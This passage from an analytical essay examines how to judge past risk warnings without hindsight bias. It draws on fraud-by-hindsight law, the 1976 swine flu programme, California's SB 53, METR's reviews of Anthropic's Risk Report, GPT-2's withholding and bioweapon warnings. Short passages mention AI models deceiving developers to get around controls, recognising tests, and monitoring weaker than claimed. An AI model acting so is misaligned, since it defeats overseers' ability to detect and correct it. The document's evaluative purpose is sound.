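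The outcome also matters less if we have better evidence. Suppose an outside evaluator reads the company's test results and can tell careful warners from careless ones nine times out of ten. If the evaluator decides that this warner was careful, the probability that they were rises from 50% to 90%, and a later non-event lowers it only to 88%. The inspection provides about as much information as eleven non-events. If it were infallible, we would learn nothing more about the warner's care from the outcome. If we judge warners by outcomes because we lack better evidence, we also have a reason to let someone inspect the test results.

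### Fraud by hindsight

American courts have had to decide how much an outcome reveals about a company's honesty. In a typical case, a company makes an optimistic statement, bad news follows, the share price drops, and investors sue, claiming that the managers must have known. Courts often reply that investors may not plead "fraud by hindsight", meaning they can't infer that a statement was dishonest from later events alone.

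*Fraud by Hindsight* (Gulati, Rachlinski and Langevoort, 2004) traces the phrase in its title to Judge Henry Friendly's opinion in *Denny v. Barber* (1978). A bank had issued a favourable report and later disclosed serious trouble with its loans and investments. Friendly pointed out that in the meantime oil prices had risen sharply and New York City had fallen into a financial crisis, events which the bank could foresee no better than the public could. In *DiLeo v. Ernst & Young* (1990), Judge Frank Easterbrook made the principle much broader. Since only a fraction of business failures involve fraud, he wrote, investors need facts besides the failure itself to separate fraud from bad luck. Courts used the phrase about twice a year before this decision and about 27 times a year afterwards.

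Gulati and colleagues accept that a failed forecast doesn't by itself make fraud more likely than not, but they argue that courts apply the "fraud by hindsight" doctrine at the wrong time. At the start of a lawsuit, the judge knows almost nothing about what the managers knew, so the outcome is informative. By trial, the judge has seen the company's documents, and the outcome adds little except bias. Judges who wanted to correct for hindsight would use the doctrine mostly in the later stages. Yet more than 90% of the 320 opinions that used the phrase between 1991 and 2002 came at the first stage, when the company was asking the court to dismiss the case.

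Gulati and colleagues also found that almost all the opinions used the doctrine to decide whether managers had meant to deceive. Few used it to decide whether an early warning sign had been important enough to disclose, although hindsight distorts that question more directly. Judges also tended to rely on reminders about hindsight, which do little to reduce the bias. Gulati and colleagues conclude that the doctrine is mainly a way for busy judges to dispose of cases they consider weak.

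Companies won 70% of the cases in which the court used the phrase and 47% of the others. This doesn't show that the doctrine caused the difference, because judges may have mentioned hindsight mostly when the investors had little other evidence. Courts also have a practical reason to be strict, since some investors sue hoping the company will settle to avoid an expensive trial.

A later event is also better evidence of what someone knew when it comes soon after their statement. Gulati and colleagues observe that if a company announces that its chief executive is leaving after a quarrel with the board, it almost certainly knew five minutes earlier and very probably knew a week earlier. Similarly, if a developer calls a model safe on Monday and reports on Tuesday that it has failed a long series of tests, people can reasonably suspect that the developer knew on Monday. There is much less reason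 for suspicion if the failure appears two years later, after attackers have found a new technique.

Most of these lawsuits involve reassurances that were followed by trouble, but the reasoning also applies to warnings of trouble that never came. A critic who calls a developer dishonest because its predicted disaster didn't happen is alleging fraud by hindsight, but a defender who says the outcome can't count at all is repeating Easterbrook's mistake. When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, that can be a good reason to ask for the test results, but it is a poor reason to conclude that the developer was dishonest.

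*Hindsight Evidence* argues that when courts treat outcomes as evidence, they may "smoke out" better evidence, because a defendant with documents that explain the outcome has a reason to show them. If a developer has good evidence and refuses to produce it, people can fairly hold the refusal against the developer, unless publishing the evidence would help attackers. Even then, an independent evaluator could read the results in confidence.

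Hindsight can also give a company too much credit for warning. Courts sometimes dismiss investors' claims because the company's documents contained cautionary language. Gulati and colleagues imagine a share prospectus that praises the company's chief executive and mentions, among many other risks, that the company depends on her health. After she has a heart attack and resigns, the sentence about her health looks like an important warning, although a sensible investor might have skipped it. If one of the harms listed in Anthropic's 93 pages of risk factors occurs, the warning about it could likewise seem more important than it did beforehand.

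### Why the harm did not happen

Friendly's point about oil prices suggests that the reason for an outcome can matter more than the outcome. In a 1991 experiment that Gulati and colleagues mention, people who learned that a freak snowstorm had decided a war showed no hindsight bias, presumably because the storm was not evidence of either army's strength.

Wittlin makes a similar point about a weather forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain before a dry Saturday. The dry day is some reason to doubt the forecaster's skill if we don't know why it stayed dry, but not if we know that the weather behaved in a way no meteorologist could have predicted.

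The example of careful and careless warners can be extended to include why a harm did not happen. Suppose each warning has a premise, such as "this model can break into hospital networks". Careful warners' premises are true 90% of the time, and careless warners' only 9% of the time. If the premise is true, the harm follows in two cases out of nine and is avoided by luck in the rest. If the premise is false, the harm never happens. Harm therefore follows 20% of careful warnings and 2% of careless ones, as before.

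| What we learn | Chance if careful | Chance if careless | Likelihood ratio | Chance the warner is careful, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harm happened | 20% | 2% | 10 | 91% |
| No harm, reason unknown | 80% | 98% | 0.82 | 45% |
| No harm, premise false | 10% | 91% | 0.11 | 10% |
| No harm, premise true | 70% | 7% | 10 | 91% |

If the harm doesn't happen and this reveals that the warning rested on a false premise, that is strong evidence against the person who warned. If the premise was true and luck prevented the harm, the outcome supports the warner as much as the harm would have. In this example, once we know whether the premise was true, learning whether anybody got hurt doesn't change our opinion of the warner.

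For example, tests of embedded chips in 1999 undermined a premise of the warnings about the year 2000. The tests were stronger evidence against the experts' projections than an unexplained quiet New Year's Day would have been, but they didn't prove that the experts had been careless. Good evidence is sometimes misleading, so one in ten careful warnings in the table has a false premise.

The method is open to abuse, since warners will tend to attribute every non-event to luck and critics will tend to blame a false premise. The warner should therefore publish the premise in advance, as with a warning split into steps. Luck also becomes a less plausible explanation each time a warner relies on it. If harm follows a true premise in two cases out of nine, the chance of five lucky escapes in a row is about 28%, and the chance of ten is about 8%. A warner with that record may be right about the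 premises but wrong about how often they lead to harm.

The reason for a warning also matters when the harm does happen. Suppose a developer warns that its model will help criminals shut down a hospital, and criminals then shut one down without using AI. The event may match the wording of the warning, but it doesn't support the premise that the model would help them. The developer deserves no more credit than the neighbour who dreamed of a crash.

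Some outcomes are stronger evidence than others, even without an investigation. *Hindsight Evidence* compares a patient who dies of a heart attack after surgery with one whose surgeons left a sponge in the abdomen. The death is worse, but the sponge is stronger evidence of negligence, because a heart attack can follow good surgery, while surgeons who take proper care almost never leave a sponge behind. Similarly, a small incident that happens exactly the way a developer's warning described may support that warning more than a larger disaster with an unclear cause.

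### The forecaster's dilemma

Even when people interpret each outcome fairly, they can be misled if they look at only some of the outcomes. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, explains what Lerch and colleagues named the forecaster's dilemma in 2017. If people check forecasts only after extreme events, forecasters have a reason to exaggerate. Somebody who predicts a financial crisis attracts little attention while the economy does well, but gets television interviews, contracts and book sales if the crisis comes.

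Judging forecasters only after non-events has the opposite effect, because every warning then looks like a mistake and the safest course is to say nothing. The Brier score, where lower is better, shows both incentives, since a forecast of 100% scores best after a disaster and a forecast of zero scores best after a non-event. Honest forecasts get the best average score only when all the cases count. If the true chance is 10%, a forecaster who says 10% scores 0.09 on average, while one who always says 100% scores 0.90 and one who always says zero scores 0.10.

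Selecting cases by outcome makes a forecaster look bad even when its probabilities are right. Suppose a developer warns of 1,000 possible disasters, correctly giving 900 of them a 5% chance each and the other 100 a 50% chance each. About 45 of the first group and 50 of the second will happen. The developer gave those 95 an average chance of 29%, so someone who investigates only them will call it complacent. Someone who looks only at the 905 that didn't happen will call it alarmist, because it gave them an average chance of 7.5%.

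Tichy gives a similar example from a supermarket. A shop can't sell fewer than zero items, so the forecast for any product that sold nothing on a given day was too high, however good the forecasting was. Likewise, a harm can't have a probability below zero, so any warning of a harm that didn't happen will seem exaggerated afterwards.

AI developers may be criticised both for giving warnings and for failing to give them. In quiet years, critics such as Mueller and Jones collect the warnings that haven't come true. After a serious incident, investigators would look for whoever had failed to warn. The safest response for a company is to say that almost anything "could" happen. If a warning of extinction came true, nobody would be left to investigate, so developers can be criticised for giving such a warning but not for failing to give one, which encourages silence.

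Tichy's remedy is to group forecasts by what the forecaster said and only then look at what happened. In the example above, 5% of the warnings in the first group and 50% of those in the second came true, as the developer had said. This method requires a complete list of the developer's models, including those it described as safe or said nothing about. Otherwise, a company that kept quiet before an incident would have a better record than one that had given it a 20% chance.

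## How can a past warning be judged on the evidence of its time?

Grouping forecasts by what the forecaster said works when there are many of them. To judge a single old warning, a reviewer has to reconstruct what the warner knew, said and did at the time. This takes eight steps:

1. Write down the exact words, who said them and when.
2. Collect the evidence that people had, or could have found, by that date, and leave out everything later.
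3. Find the probability the warner gave, or infer it from the wording.
4. Compare it with independent estimates from the same period.
5. Check whether the recommended action was worth its cost at that probability.
6. Look for stated doubts, and for conditions under which the warner would change course.
7. Check whether the warner behaved like someone who believed the warning.
8. Check whether the warner revised it as new evidence came in.

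The US swine flu programme of 1976 is a good case to practise on because the feared pandemic never came and there is an unusually detailed account of the decision. Joseph Califano, who became secretary of health, education and welfare in 1977, commissioned that account, *The Swine Flu Affair*, to learn lessons for the next emergency. Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) reconstructed events from official files, press reports and interviews with as many participants as they could reach.

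### The outbreak at Fort Dix

In January 1976 many recruits at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey, caught respiratory infections. One refused to go to hospital, joined an overnight hike and died. On 12 February the Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified swine flu in four recruits, including the one who died. Scientists believed that a similar virus had caused the pandemic of 1918, which killed about 500,000 Americans, and hardly anybody under 50 had antibodies against it.

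By March investigators had found 13 cases at the camp, and blood tests suggested that the virus had infected up to 500 recruits. They found no spread between people anywhere else, whether in New Jersey, at other army camps or abroad. On 10 March the CDC's director, David Sencer, met the agency's vaccine advisory committee, which agreed that a pandemic was possible and that manufacturers should start making vaccine. Sencer then wrote a memo proposing to vaccinate the whole population. President Gerald Ford announced the programme on 24 March and asked Congress for $135 million.

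Vaccinations began on 1 October, and more than 40 million civilians received one. That autumn doctors found only one case of swine flu that they could not trace directly to pigs. On 16 December the government suspended the programme because some vaccinated people had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysing and occasionally fatal illness. In early data, the risk of the syndrome after vaccination was about 1 in 105,000, eleven times the risk without vaccination, and the risk of death was 1 in 2 million. Those rates imply about 380 cases and 20 deaths among 40 million vaccinated people.

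### Which warning?

There was no single swine flu warning. The claim grew stronger as it moved up the government:

| Date in 1976 | Who | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Most committee members, privately | A 2% to 20% chance of a pandemic |
| 13 March | Sencer, in the memo | "A strong possibility" of widespread swine flu in 1976–77 |
| 15 March | Health secretary David Mathews, to the budget director | "There will be a major flu epidemic this coming fall", with a million American deaths |
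| 24 March | Ford, in public | "There could be an epidemic", and nobody knows how serious it would be |

Mathews's note was unsound when he wrote it, because he presented a possibility as a certainty and assumed that the virus would be as deadly as in 1918, which nobody on the committee had predicted. Ford's public statement was more cautious than the papers it was based on. Someone who quoted only Mathews could therefore reach the opposite verdict from someone who quoted only Ford.

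### Was the probability reasonable?

Officials avoided estimating the probability of a pandemic. When Mathews asked how likely one was, an aide replied "Unknown". Mathews took this to mean more than zero and considered that enough for action. Sencer and Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, were proud of refusing to give a number, although Cooper once offered "one to 99".

The range of 2% to 20% comes from interviews held after the pandemic had failed to appear, so hindsight may have affected it. A reviewer would do better to use the estimates some of the experts gave anonymously to an academic study a few weeks after the meeting, when they could not know the outcome.

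The range also does not separate the chance that the virus would spread from the chance that it would be severe. Some members may have had similar figures in mind for each. If both were 2%, the chance of another 1918 was 1 in 2,500, and if both were 20%, it was 1 in 25. Even the top of the range, for a pandemic of any severity, was too low to call "a strong possibility." Sencer used the phrase only about spread, but the memo listed the deaths of 1918 among its opening facts, and readers in Washington connected the two.

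The evidence behind these estimates was mixed. The virus had passed between people, which doctors had not seen on this scale since the 1920s, and its surface proteins differed from those of the flu then in circulation. Both previous changes of that kind, in 1957 and 1968, had led to pandemics. The more ambitious theories had less support. Edwin Kilbourne, an eminent virologist who thought a pandemic very likely, argued from the dates 1946, 1957 and 1968 that pandemics came every eleven years, which would put the next one in 1979. Two other scientists thought that old flu viruses returned in sequence, but they had expected a swine-like one between 1985 and 1991. At Fort Dix, an ordinary strain had quickly displaced the new virus.

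The agreement among experts was weaker evidence than it looked. Sencer nominated the committee's members and chaired the meeting, and everyone relied on the same few pandemics. Ford invited prominent scientists to the White House and asked for a show of hands. They all raised their hands, but one later regretted not objecting. Staff had not invited Russell Alexander, the committee member with the clearest doubts.

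People outside this circle were calmer. In April, experts at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva recommended emergency measures, including stockpiling vaccine. Britain planned to vaccinate only high-risk groups and keep a small stockpile, and Canada planned to vaccinate about half its population. Most countries could not have afforded the American plan, which explains part of the difference. But these governments also had the same evidence and did not consider the danger great enough to vaccinate everybody.

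In *Reflections*, the book's closing chapter, Neustadt and Fineberg write that the conclusions did not contradict the evidence, but that "the paucity of evidence belied the force with which conclusions were ...".

### Was the programme worth its cost?

Reuel Stallones, a committee member, used a table to compare four cases: a pandemic or no pandemic, each with or without a programme. In his table, only a pandemic without a programme harmed public health, so he concluded that the programme had to go ahead. This reasoning assumes that the programme costs nothing, which makes the cost-loss threshold zero and would justify any programme against any conceivable disease.

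A rough estimate of the cost per life saved is a fairer test. Sencer's memo put the 1918 death rate at more than 400 per 100,000 Americans. The experts expected antibiotics to keep deaths below that, so this estimate assumes a pandemic one tenth as deadly, which would have killed about 85,000 of the 213 million people then in the country. It also assumes that vaccination would have prevented half of those deaths. At a 2% chance of a pandemic, the programme would have saved about 850 lives on average, at roughly $160,000 each. At 20%, it would have saved about 8,500, at $16,000 each. Even the higher figure is less than $1 million in today's money, so spending $135 million was reasonable at any probability the experts had in mind.

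But the programme combined two decisions, whether to make the vaccine and whether to inject it. The first was urgent, because vaccine grows in eggs and manufacturers had to know within about two weeks whether to buy more. Nobody had to decide in March whether to inject the vaccine. Alexander wanted to make it and then wait for another outbreak before using it, because he thought doctors should be cautious about putting foreign material into 200 million bodies. Sencer's staff replied that a vaccine takes two weeks to give immunity, and by then flu could have spread through a whole city while air travellers carried it to others.

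Suppose that waiting would have lost a quarter of the benefit, or about 10,600 lives in a pandemic. Suppose too that vaccinating everybody would have killed one person in two million, or about 107 people. Vaccinating in advance then saves more lives on average than it takes if the chance of a pandemic is above 1%. Even a committee member who put the chance at 2% in March could therefore have supported Sencer.

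The figure of one in two million dates from after the suspension, so it would be unfair to hold it against anyone who decided in March, but it is fair to ask whether they had looked for side effects. The CDC doctor in charge of surveillance expected some neurological complications but did not know how common they would be, and nobody worked out what to do if they were rare. In November Denton Peterson, a Minnesota health official worried by one patient, found earlier reports of Guillain-Barré after flu vaccination by searching the medical literature, which anybody could have done in the spring.

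### Conditions for changing course

At the March meeting, Alexander asked what evidence would make the government stop preparing to vaccinate everybody and instead stockpile the vaccine. According to a *New York Times* reporter who was there, nobody answered. After the announcement, Alexander wrote to urge Sencer to hold off if there were no significant outbreaks by September.

No more human spread was found before October. How much this should have lowered the estimated chance of a pandemic depends on how likely such spread was to be found by then if a pandemic was coming. Suppose that likelihood was 80%. Someone who started with an estimate of 20% should then have fallen to about 5%, and someone who started at 2% to about 0.4%. If the threshold for vaccinating was a 1% chance of a pandemic, the first should have gone ahead and the second should have waited.

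Officials could not make this comparison because they had never stated a probability. Neustadt and Fineberg argue that as long as Cooper told Ford that a pandemic was possible and its likelihood unknown, Ford had no grounds for changing his mind. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, recommended formal re-evaluations at fixed points. Sencer replied that there had been three reviews, in June, July and December. Neustadt and Fineberg answer that reviewers need a list of the original assumptions to check. Sencer's plan had assumed, among other things, that one dose per person would be enough, that stockpiling was useless and that Congress would not need to pass a law about liability. They suggest he could have set an automatic trigger for vaccination, such as a second outbreak of a certain size.

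Most of the evidence suggests that the officials believed their own warning. CDC staff expected blame either way, for wasting money if there was no pandemic and for failing to protect everyone if there was one. An NBC reporter who went through Ford's political advisers found none who were enthusiastic about the programme. Several participants did have other motives. Cooper wanted the public to value preventive medicine, and Stallones wanted recognition for epidemiology. These motives may have made them less critical of the evidence, but they are not signs of insincerity.

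Officials' vaccine planning fits the warning badly. The deadliest wave of the 1918 pandemic had begun in August. The day after Ford's announcement, a manufacturer's chief virologist told officials that they "couldn't possibly" have 200 million doses by autumn, but they left the plan as it was. If they took an early pandemic seriously, they should have decided who would get the first doses. Their failure to do so looks more like poor planning than disbelief in the warning.

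### If the pandemic had come

We can test how far a criticism depends on the outcome by imagining a different outcome and seeing whether the criticism still holds. Most of Neustadt and Fineberg's criticisms would hold even if the pandemic had come. They list seven main features of the decision-making, none of which is the absence of a pandemic. The seven include overconfidence in theories built on little evidence, a commitment to decide more than was necessary and a failure to prepare for reconsideration.

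Some of the faults would have mattered more in a pandemic. The first trials did not test two doses in young people, although several outside scientists had asked for this. Children turned out to need two doses, and there was enough suitable vaccine for only one child in twelve.

The objection to bundling the decisions is harder to separate from the outcome. If swine flu had swept the country in November, vaccinating from October would have looked far-sighted. Neustadt and Fineberg maintain that waiting for a trigger would have served the country well even then, because sceptical state officials said they could have planned and vaccinated within two months of a new outbreak. Nobody tested that claim. The damage to the CDC's reputation depends even more on the outcome, although Neustadt and Fineberg point out that a pandemic was always more likely not to happen, and that Sencer should have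 planned for that.

### Reviewing without knowing the outcome

Neustadt and Fineberg and everyone they interviewed knew the outcome, and the two acknowledge that they were choosing among imperfect memories with the benefit of hindsight. In a stricter review, one person, who could know the outcome, would assemble the documents up to a cut-off date, and others who did not know it would judge them.

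For the swine flu case, the file might end on 24 March 1976 and contain the laboratory results, the minutes, Sencer's memo and the public criticism. The compiler could replace the names and describe the disease only as a new virus at a military camp. Reviewers would receive this file along with files on outbreaks that did become pandemics, so they could not assume a false alarm. They would write down their own probability of a pandemic and their verdict on the warning, then guess what happened. If they guessed right much more often than chance and the evidence in the files could not explain it, the disguise probably failed.

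Blind reviewers can do all of the first seven steps, because the only later evidence those steps use is behaviour soon after the warning. Checking for revisions is harder to do blind, because later evidence gradually reveals the outcome. The compiler can release that evidence in stages, for example in June and September, and ask for a new verdict each time, but by December the absence of cases largely reveals the outcome.

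The weakness of this method is that whoever compiles the file might choose documents that make the warning look foolish. Setting the selection rule in advance helps, as does letting a critic and a defender of the warning each add documents.

It is much easier to review a warning before it resolves, because nobody yet knows the outcome.

### Reasonableness in California law

Courts already use similar standards in negligence cases and in suits that allege fraud by hindsight. California applied the idea to AI developers in SB 53, a law Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025.

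The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains that under California's SB 53, a frontier developer, a company that trains the most advanced models, must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. According to the guide *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, the rule covers statements about risk "from its frontier models" and about how the company manages that risk. The rule exempts statements "made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances".

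A developer must meet both conditions of the exception, so sincerity alone does not protect a company that ignored its own test results. "Under the circumstances" most naturally refers to the circumstances when the company spoke, so the test is whether the statement was reasonable when it was made. A false alarm would not break the rule if the company raised it honestly and on adequate grounds.

The rule's wording covers false statements that overstate catastrophic risk as well as those that understate it. A company that announced that its model could help terrorists make a virus, when its tests had shown the opposite, would be as liable as one that hid a dangerous result. In practice, most exaggerated warnings would go unpunished. A claim that AI in general may kill everyone is probably not a statement about the company's own models, and it is very difficult to prove that a forecast of 10%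 was false rather than poorly supported. The rule is therefore more useful against misreported evidence than against inflated probabilities.

The exception was a late addition, listed among the amendments in a California State Assembly committee analysis. Another amendment limited some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, so reviewers will not see reports of some near misses. Developers must still report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

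Readers commenting on the guide disagreed about whether the ban could make companies say less. One argued that developers already had reasons to avoid the subject, and another replied that an incentive can always get stronger. The second reader still thought the penalty worthwhile if the law also made companies publish enough detail, so that they couldn't stay silent.

SB 53 also protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that their information reveals one, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill. For anonymous reports inside a large company, a good-faith belief is enough. Neither standard requires the danger to materialise. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that employees can report a large developer for false statements about its published safety framework, which gives the authorities a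 way to get evidence that outsiders lack.

### METR's review of a reassurance

The same procedure works for a claim that a danger is small. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that there was little risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. It set out eight numbered claims, such as that the company's models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. It also listed ways it might be wrong, including that models may recognize tests more often than the company thinks. Unlike Sencer's memo, the report gives reviewers separate premises to check.

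In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

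They reached this verdict before anyone could know how the models would behave over the following years. If nothing goes wrong, the report's support will still have been inadequate. Their reason for agreeing also matters for the next model, because limited capability stops being reassuring as models improve.

Earlier in the year, METR had similarly concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of "very low" risk from AI that automates research. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

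### What embedded evaluators can see and publish

All these reviews depended on what Anthropic showed METR. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues had only the company's internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed their review but did neither, and they did not change any conclusions at its request.

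The terms for later work are different. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun to give a METR team access like an employee's. Six METR staff have company equipment, a workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

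Anthropic says it keeps some information from the public because it might help malicious actors or might be commercially sensitive, like details of computing power and training. METR's evaluators say in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that they could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up its competitors.

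METR may disclose that redactions took place and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they can't check the reasoning based on it. This is a serious gap because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

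SE Gyges argued in September 2026, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that METR is not independent enough for readers to take its word. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have close friends at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with employees of some of those companies. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. METR has repeatedly criticised the risk reports, which is some evidence that these ties do not silence it. But those criticisms did Anthropic little harm, and they do not show what would happen if METR wanted to stop a profitable release.

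Evaluators inside a company are most useful for judging its warnings when they record what it knew on a given date. This can include the test results behind a warning, the probabilities that staff gave privately and whether the company restricted the model it called dangerous. Neustadt and Fineberg had to reconstruct this kind of evidence from interviews a year later. If METR kept a dated, unredacted file and the company agreed to release it once the commercial secrets were no longer sensitive, later reviewers could start from that file.

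## How do AI developers' past warnings fare by this standard?

Nobody kept a dated, unredacted file for AI developers' best-known warnings, but the original statements survive, as do reactions from before anyone knew the outcome. In 2019 OpenAI withheld a language model because people might misuse it. In 2023 and 2025 Anthropic warned that AI might help people make biological weapons, and in 2026 it restricted a model that was very good at hacking. Each warning looks different if we judge it by the evidence of its time rather than by what happened next.

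### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any piece of text, but it published only a version 8% of the full size. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) attributed this decision to "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". The malicious uses it listed were misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords).

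OpenAI released the full model that November and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", so by outcome alone this warning was a false alarm. But the nine months before the release were a poor test, because the public had only smaller versions, the largest about half the full size. Hardly anyone outside OpenAI and its research partners could have misused the full model. OpenAI also admitted that it could not know about every threat.

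The original statement was milder than its reputation. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It conceded that some researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and give the field time for discussion. It promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. Press coverage turned this into a story about research "too dangerous to release", according to The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an essay asking the company to publish the model.

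Reactions from February 2019 are useful for judging the GPT-2 warning because nobody then could know what would happen, but they were divided. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described general amazement and concern, but found that academics in language processing were mostly negative, complaining that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was holding it back to attract publicity. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. The digital rights group EFF took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but thought it had handled the release badly and pointed to the risks of hinting at dangers without backing up the claim.

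EFF had the strongest point. OpenAI's evidence showed that GPT-2 could write fluently, but not that a spammer or propagandist would find it cheaper or better than the methods they already used. On familiar topics, about half of GPT-2's attempts were reasonable, although it sometimes described fires burning under water, and OpenAI had picked the published samples by hand. OpenAI also gave no probability of misuse and did not say what finding would persuade it to release the rest.

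On the other hand, withholding GPT-2 did little harm. It delayed other researchers' access by nine months, and OpenAI could reverse the decision at any time, so even a small chance of serious misuse might have justified it. The benefit was also limited, because other groups could build similar models, and some had released larger ones by November. Withholding the model was reasonable as a temporary trial, but the evidence of danger was weak.

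The studies that OpenAI published in November supported part of the warning. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on the detector alone. So GPT-2 could do some of what OpenAI had feared, but the company had not found anyone using it that way.

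OpenAI was more willing to release the full model because its credibility score was only 0.19 points higher than the half-size version's. But each step of a staged release can look harmless compared with the last, and the full model scored 0.84 points higher than the quarter-size version OpenAI had released in May. MIT Technology Review reported at the time that OpenAI still concluded staged release was worth repeating.

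Jack Clark, who co-wrote the 2019 GPT-2 announcement and later co-founded Anthropic, looked back on it in 2024. By then Clark had become wary of policies that depend on "a very confident risk model", and worried that governments would keep any powers they were given to deal with AI. Clark also disagreed with some AI policy specialists' ideas, such as licensing AI developers, but still supported the announcement's recommendation that governments monitor the spread of AI and measure what it can do. These second thoughts are about which policies a warning can justify, and they don't show that withholding GPT-2 was unreasonable on the evidence available in 2019.

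OpenAI's internal records could change the verdict. If staff had tried the model on realistic phishing or propaganda tasks and found it useless, the warning was unsound. If they had good reason to think rivals would need a year to catch up, the case for withholding the model was stronger than it appeared. Messages showing that they wanted publicity would be a reason to doubt their sincerity, but would not settle whether the model was dangerous.

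### Biological weapons

On 25 July 2023 Dario Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee about a six-month study in which Anthropic and biosecurity experts tested whether AI could supply the knowledge that people need to make biological weapons but can't find in textbooks or on Google. He reported that existing models could supply some of it, but "incompletely and unreliably" (Amodei, 2023, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*). Extrapolating two to three years ahead, he saw "a substantial risk" that AI would be able to "fill in all the missing pieces", but only "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place".

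*Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) shows that Amodei left out that condition when he spoke at the hearing, and said instead that AI might enable "many more actors to carry out large scale biological attacks". The time horizon also became shorter. Before Amodei spoke, Senator Richard Blumenthal said that several witnesses expected some of the worst biological dangers within two years. According to IBJ's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons*, Amodei feared that people could use AI to create dangerous viruses "in as little as two years". A reader of that article might have declared the warning wrong in July 2025, a year before Amodei's longer horizon ended.

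The three years ended in July 2026 without a publicly known large-scale biological attack that AI had made possible, so the warning was another false alarm if judged by outcome alone. Amodei had forecast a capability that he argued would let more people attempt an attack, but he did not predict that one would happen. An attack would also require somebody with the motive, materials and laboratory skill to carry it out, so the lack of one is weak evidence about what the models can do.

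It is also still unclear whether the capability forecast came true, although its deadline has passed. Amodei described the research only "at a very coarse level of detail" and never publicly listed the missing pieces. That was sensible, because such a list might help an attacker, but it means outsiders cannot check whether AI can now supply them all. The forecast also concerned AI without guardrails, and a refusal from a model with guardrails doesn't show what it could do without them.

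Later evidence points in the direction Amodei expected. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, which its safety policy calls AI Safety Level 3. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its previous model had not needed them. By June 2026 Anthropic considered its newest models a substantial risk because they could help malicious actors. It reported that they had beaten specialised systems at predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. However, the virus was one used in gene therapy, and shell assembly is the easiest such trait to predict. Models have clearly improved at biology since 2023, but this result is far from proving that they can fill every gap in making a weapon.

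In its May 2025 decision, Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed the stricter safeguards. This described the state of its tests rather than predicting an attack, so the absence of an attack cannot show that it was wrong.

The safeguards also had fairly small drawbacks. They blocked a narrow class of weapons-related answers, required moderately more computing and occasionally stopped a legitimate question. Anthropic also tightened its security against theft of the model. If there was even a small chance that Opus 4 could help someone start a pandemic, these precautions were worth taking. Unlike the swine flu officials in 1976, Anthropic said what would make it change course. It might remove the protections if further testing showed that the model was below the danger threshold, though it did not say in the announcement which test results would show this.

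Critics found a more serious gap in Anthropic's updated policy. In 2023, the company had promised to define the next safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that the updated policy did not publicly define ASL-4, yet the company said it had ruled out that Opus 4 needed ASL-4 protections. Outsiders can't check that claim without knowing how ASL-4 is defined. The same essay quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, who said of making something like Covid or a more dangerous flu that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". Kaplan's remark is compatible with the official statement but sounds much more like a forecast of harm.

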